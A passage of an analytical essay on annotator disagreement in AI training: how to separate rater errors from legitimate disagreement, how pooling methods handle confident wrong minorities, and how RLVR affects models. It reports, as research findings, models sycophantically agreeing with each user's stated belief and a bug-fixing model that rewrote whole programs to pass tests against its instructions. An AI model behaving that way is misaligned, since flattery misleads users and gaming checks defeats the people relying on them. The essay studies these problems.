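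Another approach estimates how much error comes from the task without examining reasons. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, do this for language models that label data on ordered scales. They give the same task to two new human raters, assuming that people and models will both make errors where the task is ambiguous. If the humans err at rate h and the model at rate m, they attribute hm/(h + m) of the model's error rate to the task and the rest to the model. With h at 20% and m at 30%, the task's share is 12 percentage points. Oddly, if the humans' rate stays at 20% and a worse model errs 60% of the time, the task's share rises to 15 points, although the task hasn't changed.

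### One shared truth or many

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, ask a broader question: does a whole task behave as if there were one right answer per item, or as if each rater had her own? They borrow from survey research, where statisticians treat every response as a true value plus error. For labelling, they divide the error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable habits, and momentary lapses such as those due to fatigue. They then allow the true value itself to differ between people:

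$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here μ_j is the shared interpretation of item j, and δ_ij is how far rater i's settled interpretation differs from it. If two people consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each stands by her answer, the difference belongs in δ, but if one of them calls it offensive on Monday and harmless on Tuesday, the change is a lapse.

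Their diagnostic uses VariErr's second round. It models the log-odds that judge k accepts the explanation that labeller i wrote for item j:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept}) = \alpha + \text{labeller}_i + \text{judge}_k + \text{item}_j + \text{pair}_{ik}$$

The pair term measures whether particular people tend to accept each other's reasoning more than you would expect from their general habits. If acceptance varies mostly from item to item, some items are hard for everyone and the raters are probably all looking for the same answer. They are probably not all looking for the same answer if acceptance varies mostly with the labeller and the pair.

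Chew and colleagues recommend a different design for each result. If there is one shared truth, they say developers should spend money on clarifying items and instructions, train the model on a consensus label and score its accuracy against that label. If truths are individual, developers should keep each rater's labels and either personalize the model to predict particular raters or groups, or train it on the distribution of labels. They should then score the model against whichever of these it was designed to predict.

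On VariErr, the average explanation had about a 90% chance of acceptance. The variation around that figure broke down as follows.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to many individual truths than to a single truth, and that developers may do better to preserve its label distributions. The numbers don't support this very strongly. They describe the ideal individual-truth pattern as having labeller and pair variance far above item variance, but here the two add up to only about a quarter of item variance. Differences between judges account for the most variance, and they mostly reflect strictness. A strict judge may read the sentences as everyone else does but expect more from an explanation. There were only four judges, so one unusual person could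 change the result, and in four of the sixteen labeller-judge pairs the rater is judging herself.

They also ran two regressions, with seemingly conflicting results. When they treated the consensus label as the truth, errors varied more between items (0.55) than between raters (0.09). When they instead used each rater's later verdict on her own work, errors varied between raters (1.41) and hardly at all between items. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error in the first regression and about a third lower odds in the second. Chew and colleagues infer that people find their own readings of ambiguous items coherent even when others disagree. That may be right, but they classed an item as ambiguous if someone had accepted more than one label for it. Such an item will almost inevitably have more labels that differ from the consensus, and raters who stand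 by their own labels help to make it ambiguous.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a separate analysis of VariErr, provides better evidence that the raters differ in stable ways. It found that the four used the labels in different proportions and weren't interchangeable. Still, a stable difference needn't be legitimate. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut, or because one group has expertise that another lacks, and they describe their diagnostic as evidence for label variation, not proof of it. They also expect most tasks to be hybrids, which seems the fairest description of VariErr.

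### Disagreement about facts

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement about a factual question can be more than noise, which makes sorting much harder. For example, medical experts disagree in informative ways when they label clinical data. Testers who search a chatbot for health misinformation need to know how the system works and how different groups of vulnerable users think, and no single tester knows all of it. Gruber and colleagues add that raters vary even in tasks that researchers have traditionally called objective, such as marking words as nouns or verbs.

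The objection defeats any rule that sorts questions by topic and settles every factual one by majority vote. It also exposes a gap in sorting by reasons. Suppose the three raters who said the mole wasn't malignant pointed to its even color and smooth border, sensible reasons that the other raters might well accept. If the biopsy finds cancer, the three were wrong, though not careless. VariErr's procedure would still class their votes as legitimate variation, because it defines an error by the reasons given for a label, not by whether the label turns out to be correct. A developer who therefore kept the 70/30 split as her target would be predicting how raters vote instead of whether the mole is cancerous.

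Supporters of sorting can reply by asking separately whether the rater reasoned competently and whether the question has an answer that doesn't depend on raters. A competent rater who gets a factual question wrong has made a reasonable mistake. Her vote belongs in the data as evidence, weighted by her reliability, but the target is the biopsy result. Fazelpour and Fleisher could accept most of this, since they too would give less weight to a judgement that rests on a fallacy. They also count seeing a dissenter's written justification as a minimal form of interaction, and VariErr's second round provides that.

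### Who judges the reasons

Someone has to decide which reasons are valid, and people disagree about that too. In one VariErr item, raters read that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints (advertising inserts) and judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater labeled the sentences contradictory because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." In the second round she rejected her own explanation, but two of her three peers accepted it. Whether her label counts as an error or a legitimate difference therefore depends on whether her judgment or her peers' is used.

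This was not an isolated case. Of the 100 labels that peers approved least, the annotators who gave them had withdrawn only 47. Acceptance also depends on who is judging. Chew and colleagues estimate that a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would have roughly a 75% chance of accepting a typical explanation, compared with 97% for a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average.

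Peer review also reintroduces majority rule later in the process. If three raters see "Strong Black Woman" as a compliment, they may be unconvinced by the fourth's explanation of why it is a stereotype and vote it out, just as they would have outvoted her label. Self-review avoids this, but it lets raters keep mistakes they won't admit.

The two reasons for valuing disagreement support different ways of deciding which opinions are mistakes. Someone who only wants accuracy should use whichever check best predicts the truth, where there is a truth to compare it with. Someone who thinks people are owed an equal say should be wary of letting peers disqualify an opinion, because an equal say, like the right to vote, doesn't depend on having good reasons.

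The best reply is that a developer can postpone the decision. If she keeps the original labels, the explanations and every verdict on them, she can safely remove any label that both its author and the author's peers reject, such as the one about the Jesuits. She can then check whether the disputed labels affect her system, and anyone who distrusts her judges can repeat the sorting with different ones.

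### A post about a vaccine

Many questions mix facts with values, so a single vote can reflect both. Suppose ten raters judge whether this post is harmful: "The flu shot gave my grandmother the flu. None of us are getting it this year." Seven say yes and three say no, and each gives a reason.

One of the three believes that the injection can cause flu, so she thinks the post is a useful warning. She is mistaken, because injected flu vaccines contain no live virus. Another knows this, but doubts that anyone would skip a vaccination because of a stranger's grandmother, which is a prediction that an experiment could test. The third expects that some readers will skip it, but thinks people should be free to tell stories about their families without anyone calling them harmful, and no experiment would show that he is wrong. One of the seven misread the question and answered whether the vaccine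 is harmful.

The developer should correct the two mistaken raters and ask them again instead of just deleting their votes. The woman who was wrong about the injection might still say no once she knows the facts, for the same reason as the man who defends family stories. If she changes to yes and the rater who misread the question changes to no, the result is seven to three again, and the soft label stays the same but no longer depends on either mistake.

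A diagnostic that gives one verdict for a whole task would not separate the factual claim, the prediction and the value judgement involved in a single post. The natural solution is to split the question. Medical evidence can settle whether the claim is true. A forecast can estimate how many readers will skip the vaccine, and the developer can check it against people's behavior. She can then give raters both answers, ask whether a post with those effects counts as harmful, and keep the spread of responses only for that question.

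Mistakes won't always separate neatly from legitimate differences, because how much evidence someone needs before calling a claim false rather than unproven depends partly on how bad she thinks it would be to get it wrong. Chew and colleagues illustrate purely factual labelling with the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. They give the correct label as "false" and mark "unverifiable" as an error, yet also say that several interpretations of the claim are justifiable.

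A developer whose system must either flag the post or leave it up still has to combine the three answers into one decision. Suppose the claim is false, the forecast is that one reader in a thousand will skip the vaccine, and 70% of properly informed raters call that harmful. Even though nobody is mistaken any longer, the system will act against the judgement of either the 70% or the 30%.

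## Minority views that are confident and wrong

Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether antibiotics cure colds. The correct answer is no, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Eighty-eight people say no, but the other twelve are certain the answer is yes, perhaps because they once took antibiotics for a cold and felt better a few days later. Unlike the post about the flu shot, this question doesn't involve a value judgement, so a faithful representation of what people think will include a false belief.

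### What each design does with the twelve

A model trained on the majority label always answers no when asked whether antibiotics cure colds. A model trained on the soft label learns the 88/12 split, so if its answers are sampled at temperature 1, it outputs a false yes 12% of the time. Halving the temperature cuts that share to 1.8%, and setting it to 0 eliminates the false answers.

As with the joke, sampling also predicts individual people less well, matching a random person's answer 79% of the time instead of 88%. Its only advantage is that it represents disagreement more faithfully, which doesn't help someone with a cold.

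Asking people how sure they are looks like an improvement, but it can make things worse. Suppose the 88 are cautious and put the probability of "no" at 70%, while the twelve are 99% sure of "yes", and so put "no" at 1%. The plain average is

$$0.88 \times 0.70 + 0.12 \times 0.01 = 0.617$$

or about 62%. The usual alternative is to average the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert the result back to a probability:

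$$0.88 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} + 0.12 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 0.194$$

This converts to about 55%. The 88 alone would have given 70%, so adding the twelve lowered the developer's estimate by 8 to 15 percentage points.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used both of these methods, along with the median and the harmonic mean, to combine forecasts from 15 language models. On the antibiotics question, the four methods give the true answer very different probabilities, and some are extremely sensitive to how certain the minority claims to be.

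| Way of pooling | "No" if the twelve are 99% sure of "yes" | "No" if they are 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Average of probabilities | 62% | 62% |
| Average of log-odds | 55% | 48% |
| Harmonic mean | 8% | 1% |

Pooling by log-odds makes the falsehood the more likely answer once the twelve people who believe it claim to be more than 99.8% sure. If even one person in the hundred reports exactly 100% confidence in the falsehood, the pooled probability of the truth is zero, whatever the other 99 think.

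There is a respectable case for log-odds, but it almost certainly doesn't apply here. Douven notes that some researchers treat the method as the standard when forecasters' judgements are independent of one another given the truth and well calibrated (things they call 99% likely happen 99% of the time). If the twelve met both conditions, the chance that all of them would be wrong at 99% confidence would be one in a trillion trillion. They have almost certainly picked up the same mistake from the same sources. The median holds up because it isn't affected by how extreme the twelve are, which here amounts to leaving them out altogether.

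### Keeping the falsehood out

Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer in one response, so whether the twelve's answer is included depends on what "reasonable" means. Sorensen and colleagues intend it for questions without an established correct answer. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. Clinical evidence shows that antibiotics don't cure colds, so by their definitions the model should simply say no. But someone has to check the evidence first, and a developer can't do that by hand for every question a chatbot might receive.

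They suggest two shortcuts. A developer could survey people, group their answers, and poll people on which ones are reasonable, requiring a minimum level of support. Or she could list unreasonable answers in advance and use software to detect whether a response implies one of them. If she bases the minimum on the share of people who hold a view, a 10% threshold admits the twelve and a 15% threshold excludes them, but neither threshold is based on medical evidence. The 15% threshold would also exclude twelve people who were right. A list can follow the evidence, but only on questions that its compilers thought of.

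Sorensen and colleagues also suggest that limiting a distributional model to a window of reasonable answers could stop it from repeating harmful opinions. On the antibiotics question, only one answer would be permitted, so the model would become accurate by giving that answer every time instead of matching the spread of answers in the population.

Another option is to give less weight to people who are often wrong. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that does this without an answer key. It first takes the votes on each question at face value to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the probable answer to every question, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and uses the new answers to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

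In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). If the twelve do no better than a coin toss on other medical questions, their weight is zero. But people with good records can be wrong too. Suppose the twelve have been right 95% of the time and the 88 only 60%. Their combined weights are then 35.3 and 35.7, so the odds in favor of the truth are only about 1.4 to 1. In the earlier example, the same reliabilities let two expert dissenters correctly overrule eight ordinary raters. This calculation, like the one for the mole, also gives too much weight to people who share a source.

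Without an answer key, the method has to estimate each rater's reliability from how well their answers agree with everyone else's, so a rater who regularly notices what the others miss will look unreliable.

Scoring raters against known outcomes avoids that problem. Douven used 160 resolved prediction-market questions to learn how much weight to give each of his 15 language models, then tested the weights on 94 later questions. The weighted forecasts beat every individual model and all four methods in the table. Past accuracy can overstate a model's skill, though. Large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than small ones that run on a local computer, but the gap fell to 8.9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Some of the large models' apparent skill probably came from training data that included the outcomes.

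The developer could also survey doctors instead of the public. That is the right choice for antibiotics, where doctors have evidence that most people lack and can produce it on request. It works less well where experts share a bias. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned toward a low price, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for every professional.

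### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version calls for balance by default, but where there is no "valid opposing perspective", the model should answer plainly, without false neutrality. For example, if the question is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should answer "Yes, of course they should!" rather than say that the question is complex and people differ. The model may also explain that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user.

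The test is whether an opposing view is valid, regardless of how many people hold it. A model following this rule should tell everyone that antibiotics don't cure colds, even if 40% of the public believed they did. But "valid" leaves as much to judgement as "reasonable" does in Overton pluralism, and an example about tall people doesn't help much with harder cases.

OpenAI treats contested questions differently. When a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, OpenAI approves of the model flipping an imaginary coin and announcing the result. The choice is random, as it is when a model samples from a 70/30 split, but here the user knows it is random and the odds don't depend on public opinion. The model should also generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked, so it may write a case for limiting city buildings to three stories without presenting the case as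 its own.

Two other rules are relevant to the twelve. By default, the model must not intentionally make untrue statements. On objective questions, the facts in its answer also shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, so a believer in antibiotics should get the same facts as a skeptic. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in December 2025, mainly to add principles for teenage users, and again in August 2026. The August revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one behind "Which antibiotic cures a cold fastest?" Neither announcement mentions a change to the rule against false neutrality.

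Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, relies less on rules. Anthropic says it generally prefers to cultivate good judgement because rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and it wants Claude to show nuance when people disagree about morality. It treats honesty as part of being ethical, and says being ethical should generally take priority over being helpful. So Claude shouldn't confirm the twelve's belief just because they would find that answer more helpful.

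Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules, which matters to anyone who wants to know how a model separates settled questions from contested ones. An outsider can compare a model's replies with a written rule against false neutrality, but would find it harder to tell when a model has shown too little nuance. Under either approach, the company decides which questions are settled, and a wrong decision would affect all its users at once.

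### When the minority is right

Such a decision can easily go wrong if it rests on what most people believe. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. A larger panel wouldn't have fixed this. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) point out in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that, by Condorcet's theorem, if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the probability that the majority is right falls toward zero as the group grows.

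Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help either, because the two sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues also asked each person to predict how others would answer. Their method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree, and those who knew better expected to be outnumbered, so both groups predicted many yes votes. Fewer people voted yes than predicted, so the method correctly chose "no".

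To show why this should work, they compare simplified versions of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the Philadelphia version, two out of three people vote yes, but 20 out of 21 would if the city were the capital. Everyone knows both figures but not which one applies, so everyone predicts a share of yes votes somewhere in between. In the Columbia version, two out of three people also vote yes, but only one in six would if the city weren't the capital.

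| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions but the correct answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. People's predictions of the vote do distinguish the questions, because 67% is fewer yes votes than people expected for Philadelphia and more than they expected for Columbia.

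Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. On the items where they had also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. On general knowledge, it made only 14% fewer errors than majority voting. People mostly predicted a nearly even vote on those questions, and the method rarely overturns a majority when the predicted vote is that close. With the artworks, it in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

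The method can only find answers that the available evidence supports, and its guarantee depends on people knowing roughly how the votes would fall in each case, which they might on the antibiotics question. If the 88 expect 20% of people to say yes, and the 12 think it is common knowledge and expect 90%, the average prediction is 28%. Only 12% say yes, so the method selects the answer the 88 gave.

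Now suppose that the twelve believe a conspiracy theory that most people have never heard of. The 88 predict that 2% will agree with it, and the twelve, who know that their view is unusual, predict 10%. The average prediction is 3%, but 12% actually agree. The method therefore picks the conspiracy theory, which is surprisingly popular because the majority doesn't know how far it has spread.

People can also cheat. If the 88 expect 13% to say yes and the twelve honestly expect 20%, the average is 13.8% and the true answer wins. If the twelve falsely claim to expect nobody to say yes, the average drops to 11.4% and the false answer wins. Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out more common than predicted, which rewards honesty. Schoenebeck and Tao designed a voting procedure for people who care which option wins, in which no group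 can gain by lying and nobody needs to be paid. It requires everyone to know how many voters would back each side regardless of the facts, and they prove that any procedure with guarantees this strong needs such knowledge. A developer rarely has that information about her raters.

Researchers have begun to adapt the idea to language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose two ways of combining several models' answers, one called "Inverse Surprising Popularity". Unlike a simple vote, both account for the models' differences and their tendency to give related answers. The paper reports that both consistently beat standard methods on a general-knowledge benchmark, a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and a real healthcare program. This approach is related to the original method but differs from it, and evidence about pooling models isn't evidence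 about pooling people. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) addresses a similar difficulty when a single model attempts a problem many times, since the correct solution may be one that the model rarely produces. The paper proposes training a model to read all the attempts, including the rare ones, and write one final solution.

The surprisingly popular method also gives one final answer, but it can't work without the minority's votes. A developer who kept only majority labels would have recorded Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. Soft labels would preserve how many people disagreed, but not what people expected others to say. A developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to keep every vote and even to ask raters what they expect others to say, but no reason to show the disagreement in the output. Someone who values disagreement for its own sake would find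 that her system used the dissenters' knowledge to choose an answer but didn't report that they had disagreed.

### Stating a view and reporting that people hold it

A chatbot can say that antibiotics don't cure colds and add that about one person in eight believes they do, which is true at least of the 100 people in the example. This reply is accurate about the medicine and represents the population faithfully. The chatbot reports that 12% of people hold the false belief, instead of asserting it in 12% of its answers.

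For settled questions in ordinary conversation, this removes nearly all the conflict, but the developer has to train for two separate targets. The target for "Do antibiotics cure colds?" is the medical answer, and the target for "How many people think so?" is the vote share. A soft label on the first question mixes the two targets and produces the 12% of false replies.

Reporting the disagreement also offers some protection if the developer is wrong about which side is right. If a model wrongly named Philadelphia as the capital but mentioned that a sizeable minority disagreed, the user would at least have a reason to check.

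A model can match the population perfectly without telling anyone about the disagreement. Suppose users reveal what they believe when they ask about antibiotics, and the model agrees with each of them. It says yes to the twelve and no to the 88, so its answers split exactly as the population does, but it corrects nobody. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that measures of pluralism based on the overall spread of a model's answers miss this kind of flattery. They want a model to say when a view is one of several, to point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence, and to change its position only for good reasons. In a small test on contested value questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, tended to follow the user's opinion and scored poorly on changing position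 for good reasons.

A report that describes the twelve accurately gives them about as much as they can reasonably claim, even if the chatbot also tells everyone that their view is false. Someone who believes that people are owed representation might object that this still takes sides, because the twelve think their view is true and not just a statistic about themselves. But an equal say in a shared decision doesn't include a right to have one's mistakes repeated as fact.

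How much a reply should say about a false belief is a separate question. A person with a cold doesn't need poll results, and mentioning them might suggest that doctors are undecided. A health official writing a leaflet needs to know exactly what the mistaken 12% believe and why. In a simulated survey, a model can answer "yes" 12% of the time without misleading anyone, because the reader knows that each answer stands for a respondent. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to invented statistics in a satirical article, which aren't lies if the user doesn't expect them to be true. The survey model could mislead people if a developer used it in a health chatbot, where users expect the answers to be true.

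Some systems can only output a decision, so they can't also report that people disagree. Software that must approve or refuse requests for antibiotics to treat a cold should refuse every time. If it faithfully represented the public instead, it would approve 12% of the requests, matching the share of people who would approve them.

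## Tasks whose answers can be checked

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%, and 30 out of 100 people say the price hasn't changed. The final price is 96% of the original, so a model that faithfully represented the 100 people's answers would be wrong 30% of the time. Similarly, code that crashes is faulty even if three in ten reviewers approve it.

Neither reason for valuing disagreement justifies including the 30 wrong answers in the output, just as neither justifies including the belief that antibiotics cure colds. Including them would make the system less accurate, and votes do not determine the correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

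People can still reasonably disagree about how to reach a correct answer. For example, two programs can pass the same tests even if one is short and cryptic and the other is longer and easier to maintain.

### Training towards the checked answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, using an automatic check to decide which attempts to reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it under that name as the last stage in training a family of open models. The models had already learned from example answers and from comparisons between better and worse replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the RLVR stage as small, with about 10,000 prompts, and as a precursor to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length in writing before they answer.

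Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}_{y \equiv y^*}\right]$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, y is the model's solution, and y* is a reference solution. The expression inside the brackets is 1 if the check treats the two solutions as equivalent and 0 otherwise. The check might compare final numbers for a mathematics problem or run tests for a program.

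In Damani and colleagues' version, the model attempts each problem eight times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

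When 70% of raters said yes, a soft label penalizes a model for giving "yes" a probability above 70%. RLVR has no such penalty, because the expected reward is the probability of producing an accepted answer, so it keeps rising until that probability reaches 100%. Rewarding the model for matching a random rater would also push it to give the majority's answer every time. On the price question, the model should give an accepted answer 100% of the time.

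RLVR can also narrow how a model reaches its answers. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that models converged on a small set of rigid reasoning patterns. This can matter even to someone who only wants correct answers. Researchers often measure whether a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of doing so. If training draws it towards a different approach and its success rate falls to 0.1%, that chance drops to 23%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable, but others became unsolvable and increasingly offset the gain.

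### Does it damage a model's grasp of disagreement?

A model that solves equations may later have to estimate how many people would find a comment hateful. Training it on thousands of problems that each have one right answer could plausibly make those estimates worse.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on five datasets. In one, raters had marked social media posts as hate speech or not. In another, they had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies. In the other three, they had judged whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and four smaller models derived from it (the smallest has 8 billion) with models of matching size trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of reply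 that people prefer.

Ni and colleagues gave each model the dataset's labelling guidelines and prompted it to predict what share of raters would say yes, considering ambiguity and cultural context. They tested the RLHF models both with immediate answers and with step-by-step reasoning. They scored the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, so a forecast of 10% for a post that 40% of raters called hateful has a gap of 0.3. Five model sizes, five datasets, and prompts with or without worked examples gave 50 matched comparisons.

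The RLVR models won only 18% of the comparisons on items where raters split sharply, but 62% on randomly chosen items, many of which raters largely agreed about. The average gaps on the sharply divided items, without worked examples, were as follows.

| Dataset | RLHF, answering straight away | RLHF, step by step | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
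| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Reasoning step by step improved the RLHF models on all five datasets. Over all 50 comparisons, it beat answering immediately 70% of the time on divided items and 72% on random ones. So reasoning itself doesn't seem to be what hurt the RLVR models.

The 18% win rate (nine of 50 comparisons in the full results) is less bad than it sounds, because an RLVR model had to beat both versions of its counterpart to win. Under that rule, three equally good methods would each win about a third of the comparisons, not half. Against each version separately, the RLVR models beat the step-by-step version in 11 of 50 comparisons and the version that answered straight away in about half.

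The divided items are also an odd test of understanding, because a model can score well on them by hedging. Ni and colleagues selected items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters, so a forecaster who said "50%" every time, without reading anything, would never be off by more than 0.167. That is smaller than every average error in the table. A better test is whether a model can tell which items will divide people. Ni and colleagues measured this on the random items. The RLVR models won 40% of those comparisons, and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

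Ni and colleagues looked for an explanation in 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different forecasts. In 85% of them, R1 assumed that all raters would apply the guideline the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. When a post attacked "the left", for example, R1 didn't count the left as a protected group, while V3 reasoned that people on the left might be offended. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code leads a model to focus on the least debatable parts of its instructions.

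That may be right, but 40 items chosen because two models disagreed about them can't establish it. V3 gave the more hedged forecast in 87.5% of the cases, which would help it on divided items whether or not it understood the raters. The RLHF models also tended to raise their forecasts for capital letters and exclamation marks. One of them predicted that 60% of raters would call the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hateful, and its RLVR counterpart predicted 30%, but none of the raters did.

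The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR either. The four smaller "RLVR" models are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating R1's output. The smallest "RLHF" model, Tülu 3.1, comes from a family whose training recipe ends with RLVR. All of these models are also several generations old, dating from early 2025 or before.

Ni and colleagues found that forcing the RLVR models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. Training on human labels helped more. Two small language models, trained on between 1,250 and 2,000 examples that were each labeled by several raters, beat the best of the large models on all three emotion datasets, the random hate speech items and the chatbot replies that divided raters. A developer who needs to predict disagreement can therefore train a separate small model for it without changing her mathematics model.

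### What newer models show

Several later studies examine whether reasoning helps a model capture disagreement, though none repeats this matched comparison. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, on three sets of inference questions with 100 raters per question. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers before and after it reasoned.

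Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the raters' answers in 19 of 21 cases, sometimes while accuracy fell. On one set of questions, Qwen3's accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%, but its distance from the raters' distribution shrank from 0.093 to 0.080. Chen and colleagues then fed one model's reasoning to another. On the same questions, the choice of reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only about 9% of the variation in distance from the raters, while the choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in distance. They conclude that reasoning determines which answer ranks first, while a model's existing tendencies mostly determine how it divides the remaining probability.

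This result is more encouraging than Ni and colleagues', but Chen and colleagues studied a different question. They compared each model before and after it reasoned, and any effect of RLVR was already present before the reasoning began.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 surveys and experiments. A score of 0 is no better than guessing that all answers are equally common, and 100 is perfect. More reasoning made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.5, compared with 32.9 for a version of DeepSeek-V3. Step-by-step prompting, which had helped Ni and colleagues' RLHF models, left V3's score almost unchanged and lowered GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1.

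Hu and colleagues found that training can harm predictions of disagreement, but they don't attribute the harm to RLVR. They compared 13 base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions did better on questions where people mostly agreed and worse on those that divided people most. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because they took the base models' answers from internal probabilities but asked the trained models to state percentages.

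It matters a great deal whether a model estimates percentages or gives its own answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that training after the base stage appears to improve a model's estimates of public opinion but narrow the range of its own answers, and that nobody yet knows which part of the training causes the narrowing. The narrowing is clear in open-ended work. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), turning on reasoning in the small model Qwen3-8B moved the model's research ideas further from the human distribution, from a distance of 0.382 to 0.590, where 1 is the maximum. Asking for estimates doesn't fully solve the problem, though. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people and models how likely various conclusions were. Gemini 3 reasoned for longer about items that divided people more, but even the pooled judgements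 of all the models tested matched people's judgements less well than one group of people's judgements matched another's.

So the evidence that RLVR itself makes models worse at predicting disagreement is weak. There is better evidence that trained models give a narrower range of answers than people do. A developer wants that narrower range on the price question, and if she needs to know how many people get it wrong, she can ask the model for an estimate and check it against a survey.

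### Correct answers that look like people's

An answer can pass a check and still be unsatisfactory. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs. With ordinary RLVR, it learned to pass the tests by rewriting programs from scratch, although they had instructed it not to in the prompt. Human programmers usually change only a few things, which makes a fix easier to review.

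Their alternative, VARL, adds a second model called a discriminator, which learns to tell human solutions from the first model's. The reward becomes

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{y \equiv y^*} \times D$$

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the solution. A fix that fails the tests earns nothing, however human it looks. One that passes earns 0.6 if the discriminator thinks there is a 60% chance that a person wrote it. The discriminator keeps training alongside the first model, so a habit that appears suspiciously often soon costs the model some of its reward.

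On the bug fixes, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR, while keeping its edits close to the size of human ones. Damani and colleagues also tried story writing, where the check was another language model choosing between the model's story and a person's. VARL raised the share of comparisons won from 2% to 22%. RLVR did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

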